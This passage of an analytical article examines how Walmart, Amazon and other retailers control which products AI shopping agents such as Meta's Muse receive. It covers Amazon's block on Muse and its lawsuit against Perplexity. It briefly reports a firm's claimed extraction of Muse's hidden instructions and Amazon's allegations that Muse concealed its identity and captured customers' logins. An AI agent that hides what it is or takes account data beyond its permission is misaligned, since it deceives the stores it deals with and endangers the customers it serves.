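The last comparison needs all four kinds of search. Suppose the four highest-ranked kettles have these average prices:

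| | New account | Account that bought cheap kettles | Effect of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | $34 | $31 | −$3 |
| Gateway | $33 | $25 | −$8 |

In this invented example, history lowers the average price by $3 on the website and by $8 on the gateway. The $5 difference means that Walmart tailors its lists more strongly for agents. Comparing only the two accounts with history would overstate the difference as $6, because the average prices for the new accounts already differ by $1.

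Researchers could test whether ads on the website affect what appears on the gateway by having a cooperating seller turn its ad campaign for a kettle on and off on randomly chosen days. If the kettle appeared on the gateway more often when the campaign was on, the ads would be the likely cause. A high gateway ranking for advertised kettles would not be enough evidence, because brands often advertise products that already sell well, and those products might rank high without ads.

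Suppose the kettle appears in 20% of searches without the campaign and 30% with it. About 290 searches under each condition would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Searches on the same day aren't fully independent, though, so the test should cover several weeks. Sales from the ads might also improve the kettle's ordinary ranking. The researchers could check for this by seeing whether the effect disappeared as soon as the campaign stopped.

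The audit could also give a rough estimate of what shoppers lose because of the gateway. Volunteers would rate the kettles from both sources without knowing where each came from. If they often preferred a kettle that appeared only on the website, Walmart's list for agents would be leaving out products shoppers wanted. The estimate could be too low, because the website's results may also leave out good kettles.

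The researchers' main obstacle is access. If they used Muse, they would see its suggestions instead of Walmart's full reply, and Muse might reword their searches. They could ask Muse to list every product it received, but a language model can leave items out by mistake. A developer with access to the gateway could control the wording of each search and record the full replies.

That developer might break Walmart's terms by running hundreds of test searches with no intention of buying, because the terms limit agents to what the shopper intends. Walmart can block agents that violate its rules. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that researchers don't commit a crime under the main US hacking law merely by breaking a website's terms of service, but the ruling wouldn't stop Walmart from closing their accounts. The most reliable audit would therefore be one that Walmart agreed to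 without knowing which accounts and searches the researchers would use.

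## How other stores and other connections divide the choice

If Walmart's list leaves out the best kettle, Muse might still find it at another store, but only if that store gives it access. That store also has its own way of deciding which products Muse sees. Retailers have made very different arrangements with outside AI systems, and Walmart's arrangements with ChatGPT and Gemini work differently from its arrangement with Muse.

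### Comparing several stores

Meta doesn't appear to have published a list of the retailers Muse can search. Profound says it extracted instructions that limit Muse to three stores per request on the open web. If they are genuine, Muse can compare stores in a single request. It isn't clear whether a search through Walmart's gateway can be one of the three, or whether Muse looks only at Walmart once a customer has linked a Walmart account. A customer could ask Muse to check two other stores, but nobody seems to have tested how it handles this.

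Comparing stores could make a customer much less likely to miss the best product. Suppose three stores sell the kettle that would suit a customer best, and each leaves it out of its results 30% of the time. If the omissions are unrelated, all three leave it out only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But a kettle with few reviews or no recorded noise level could do badly in all three searches for the same reason, and the figure would then be closer to 30%.

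Muse can't find products that only Walmart sells, such as Walmart's own brands, at other stores. It also has to compare the full cost, since a $31 kettle with a $7 delivery fee costs more than a $36 kettle with free delivery. Each store still ranks the products on its own site, so none of the three selections Muse would choose from is neutral.

The company that selects the products depends on where the customer shops and which AI system they use:

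| AI system and store | Who selects the products |
|---|---|
| Muse at Walmart | Walmart returns a list, and Muse picks from it |
| Muse on the open web | Muse chooses the stores, each store ranks its products, and Muse picks |
| Muse at Amazon | Amazon blocks Muse, so it receives no products |
| Muse at Home Depot or through Instacart | Not public |
| ChatGPT or Gemini, then Walmart | The chatbot selects first, and Walmart selects what the customer sees next |
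| Amazon's own assistant | Amazon does both |

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday, September 20, 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had already asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined, according to Constantin (2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

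Besides complaining that Muse didn't identify itself, Amazon said Meta had never told it that Muse would use the store. It also accused Muse of scraping data from customers' accounts and said the agent appeared to capture and store their login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage but can't see them. Both companies could be right, since Meta's systems could store a password that Muse's language model never receives.

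The block removes Amazon's store from any comparison Muse makes. Muse might still learn from a review site that Amazon sells a kettle, but it couldn't check Amazon's current price or order the kettle there.

Amazon has restricted other companies' AI systems too. In November 2025, it blocked the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch live web pages and another that gathers pages for OpenAI's search engine, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Such a block affects even shoppers who only want advice, because the chatbot can't read Amazon's current pages.

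Amazon promotes its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that the assistant would start answering some search bar queries by default. Amazon's customers depend on one company for both the ranking and the recommendation. At Walmart, Muse at least gives the customer a second company's judgment of the products on the list.

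### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon's legal power to keep agents out depends partly on its case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a judge granted a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued, but the appeals court soon put it on hold.

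On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out the injunction. The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) said that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is a tool that helps the user do so.

This conclusion relied on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

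Muse's browser, by contrast, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so when Muse opens an Amazon page, a computer that Meta operates makes the request. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open whether a company could control an agent in a way that counts as access. Amazon might therefore have a stronger case against Meta than against Perplexity. Meta could answer that each machine is used for one person and follows that person's directions. No court appears to have ruled on this.

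The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon relies on those terms in its notice to Muse users. A store can also block an agent it detects, as Amazon did with Muse less than seven weeks after losing the appeal.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. This appears to be the latest decision in the case.

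On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin, relies on contract law rather than hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on the description of Perplexity's system that the court had at the time.

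### Home Depot and Instacart

Home Depot falls between Amazon and Walmart because it requires agents to identify themselves and their customer. PYMNTS reported on October 29 that Home Depot and Meta were still discussing how Muse should do this.

The condition determines which agents can enter, but not which products they see. If Muse used Home Depot's ordinary website, it would see the store's ranked pages and could sort them. If Home Depot built a connection like Walmart's, its own system would return the products. Identification could affect the results either way, because a store that recognizes the agent and the customer can tailor them, for example by giving agents a different selection than people see.

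Instacart, which delivers groceries from many supermarket chains, also has a partnership with Muse, but the terms don't appear to be public. If Muse uses Instacart's search, then Instacart selects the products, much as Walmart does on its gateway. The customer would have more stores to choose from, but a single company would still rank all the products.

### Walmart inside ChatGPT and Gemini

With ChatGPT and Gemini, the outside AI system makes the first selection. At an investor conference on January 13, an interviewer asked Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of Walmart's AI products, who chooses Walmart over its competitors. Danker answered that ChatGPT and Gemini have their own algorithms for deciding which products to show, according to the event transcript, Walmart's *ICR Conference* (2026).

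Under the plan Walmart (2026) announced with Google that month, Walmart takes over later. Gemini includes Walmart's products when they are relevant to a conversation, and if the customer is interested in one, Walmart's shopping agent opens in what Danker called a window inside Gemini. Customers who link their accounts can combine the product with items already in their Walmart cart, and Walmart recommends other products based on what they have bought online and in its stores.

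ChatGPT began with a simpler version that let customers buy a Walmart product without entering a Walmart window. In March, Danker called that version "a very temporary moment in time" and said that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, would replace it within a month. In the new design, which he describes in Walmart's transcript *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), the customer taps a product that ChatGPT has found and Sparky opens. Sparky then determines which items to show and in what order.

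Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT for a quiet kettle, sees three kettles from three stores, and taps the one from Walmart. Walmart's ranking may have had little effect on that choice, though ChatGPT could use only the product information available to it. Sparky might then suggest a water filter or another kettle, and Walmart controls those suggestions.

With Muse, the two steps are reversed, so Walmart's system first selects some kettles and Muse then picks one. Walmart therefore has more control over which kettle the customer buys through Muse than through ChatGPT, if the customer has already decided to shop at Walmart. It may have less control over what else goes in the cart, because Muse can ignore a suggested water filter that a person looking at Sparky's window might have bought.

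In ChatGPT, Walmart's position is similar to that of a marketplace seller on Walmart's site, since another company's ranking determines whether customers see its products. Danker wasn't worried. He argued that the assistants will show Walmart often because their users want a wide selection, low prices and fast delivery, and an assistant that ignores those preferences will lose users. Walmart could make the same argument to its sellers about its own ranking. The argument is reasonable, but neither Walmart nor the sellers can use it to check why a particular product didn't appear.

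### What the commerce protocols cover

These connections use protocols, which are shared rules for the messages that companies' systems exchange. Walmart built its Gemini service on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google introduced in January 2026 with Walmart and other companies. A store that uses UCP publishes a machine-readable file listing the operations it supports, such as linking a customer's account, starting a checkout or tracking an order. An agent reads the file and then sends its requests in the standard format, so Google doesn't need a different checkout system for every store.

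OpenAI and Stripe released a similar standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025 for purchases in ChatGPT. Google has a separate standard for payments, the Agent Payments Protocol.

| Protocol | What it standardizes |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | How an AI system finds and uses another company's tools, for shopping or anything else |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | How an agent finds out what a store supports, links accounts, checks out and follows orders |
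| Agentic Commerce Protocol | How a store shares product data and completes a checkout with an AI system |
| Agent Payments Protocol | How an agent proves that the customer authorized a payment |

None of these protocols determines how a store or an AI system ranks products. A protocol can specify which field holds a product's price, for example, without specifying which product comes first. The company that runs the search decides the order. Walmart runs the search when Muse uses the gateway, while OpenAI or Google runs the first search when a customer starts in ChatGPT or Gemini. If Walmart moved its gateway from MCP to UCP but kept the same search, Muse could receive the same kettles in the same order.

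Protocols could still make a ranking easier to understand. A standard reply could include a label for paid placement, the total number of matching products and the method used to sort them. Agents could then handle this information the same way at every store, but they would still depend on each store to fill in the fields honestly.

### The retailers' reasons for control

Amazon objects to outside agents first on accuracy, telling the court that Perplexity's assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. In the shopping experiments described earlier, agents sometimes passed over a cheaper or better-rated product, which suggests the risk is real. But the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It also wasn't clear that customers would blame Amazon for the mistakes of an assistant they had chosen to use.

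Amazon also says that agents bypass the personalization on its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their history. Losing that personalization isn't always bad for the customer, as the example of the landlord's cheap kettles showed.

Amazon cited researchers who had found security risks in Perplexity's product. The court gave this evidence limited weight. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the problems, and Perplexity had since addressed them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Security could still be a good reason to restrict a different agent, since a hijacked program that can sign in to an account and buy things could do a lot of damage.

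Walmart makes a similar case for protecting customers' data, but uses it to explain how it works with outside companies rather than to justify keeping them out. Danker said in January that Walmart doesn't share what it learns about customers with OpenAI or Google. The companies have to exchange a few details to complete an order, and he said customers must explicitly agree to this first. Limiting what it shares protects customers' privacy and keeps valuable data from possible competitors.

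Walmart's main commercial reason for giving chatbots access is that shopping often starts elsewhere. In Danker's example, someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, without intending to buy anything, and the chatbot suggests a stain remover that Walmart sells. If Walmart blocked the chatbot, another store would probably make the sale.

Early purchases offer some support for this. Danker said in March that the top two purchases from Walmart in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements, while people using the search box in Walmart's own app mostly bought groceries such as bananas, bread and milk. He concluded that ChatGPT brought Walmart additional sales, but some of those customers might have bought the supplements at Walmart anyway. To find out, Walmart would need to compare the total spending of similar customers with and without access to the service.

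Letting agents in may also cost stores money. In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. Danker compared working with AI companies to buying search ads, which stores have long used to reach customers who begin their search elsewhere.

### The case for agents that can search freely

Perplexity argues that an agent should have the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a program working for a customer may open Amazon's site, read the reviews and compare prices with another store's, because the customer may do so. If the store can choose which programs to admit, it can keep out the ones best at finding lower prices elsewhere.

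The Ninth Circuit accepted part of this reasoning, finding that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping an assistant enter the store. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

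Perplexity also called Amazon's suit an attempt to suppress a rival AI product that undermines Amazon's ads and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) likewise suggested that Amazon's real concern might be lost advertising, because targeted ads don't work if no person looks at the products.

Amazon has a lot of advertising revenue to lose. It made about $68.6 billion from ads in 2025, according to Huxiu's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026). That was nearly a tenth of its total revenue, compared with less than 1% at Walmart. The difference fits the theory that Amazon blocks agents to protect its ads, but doesn't prove it, because Amazon is also the larger online store and has less need for outside agents to bring it customers.

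Amazon replies that it is asking for ordinary business conduct. Constantin reports that its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said apps that shop on a customer's behalf should be open about it and accept a business's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines.

Hendrickson's statement contains two demands. An agent can meet the first by identifying itself. That seems reasonable, since a store needs to be able to trace a faulty order or stop a program that overloads its site. The second would let Amazon refuse even an honest, accurate agent that its customers want to use. In practice the two are connected, because an agent that identifies itself is much easier to block. The central dispute in the Perplexity case was over Perplexity's decision not to send a signal that an AI agent was in use. Amazon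 could have used that signal to block the assistant.

A store can also admit agents and protect its advertising, as long as it controls which products they receive. In March, an interviewer asked Danker whether ads would disappear if computers, not people, looked at the products. He replied that someone would still have to choose which items appear and in what order, and that this choice "still factors the advertisers' needs in, in exactly the same way." He added that customers would use such agents only if the agents chose much as the customers would have, so Walmart would have a reason to keep the products relevant. That reason is weaker when an advertised kettle is good enough that the customer never looks for a better one.

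Danker's answer is strong evidence that Walmart expected advertisers to keep some influence over the products it shows to agents. But he was speaking about agents in general, more than seven months before Walmart introduced the gateway, so his answer doesn't establish that paid placement affects the lists Muse receives.
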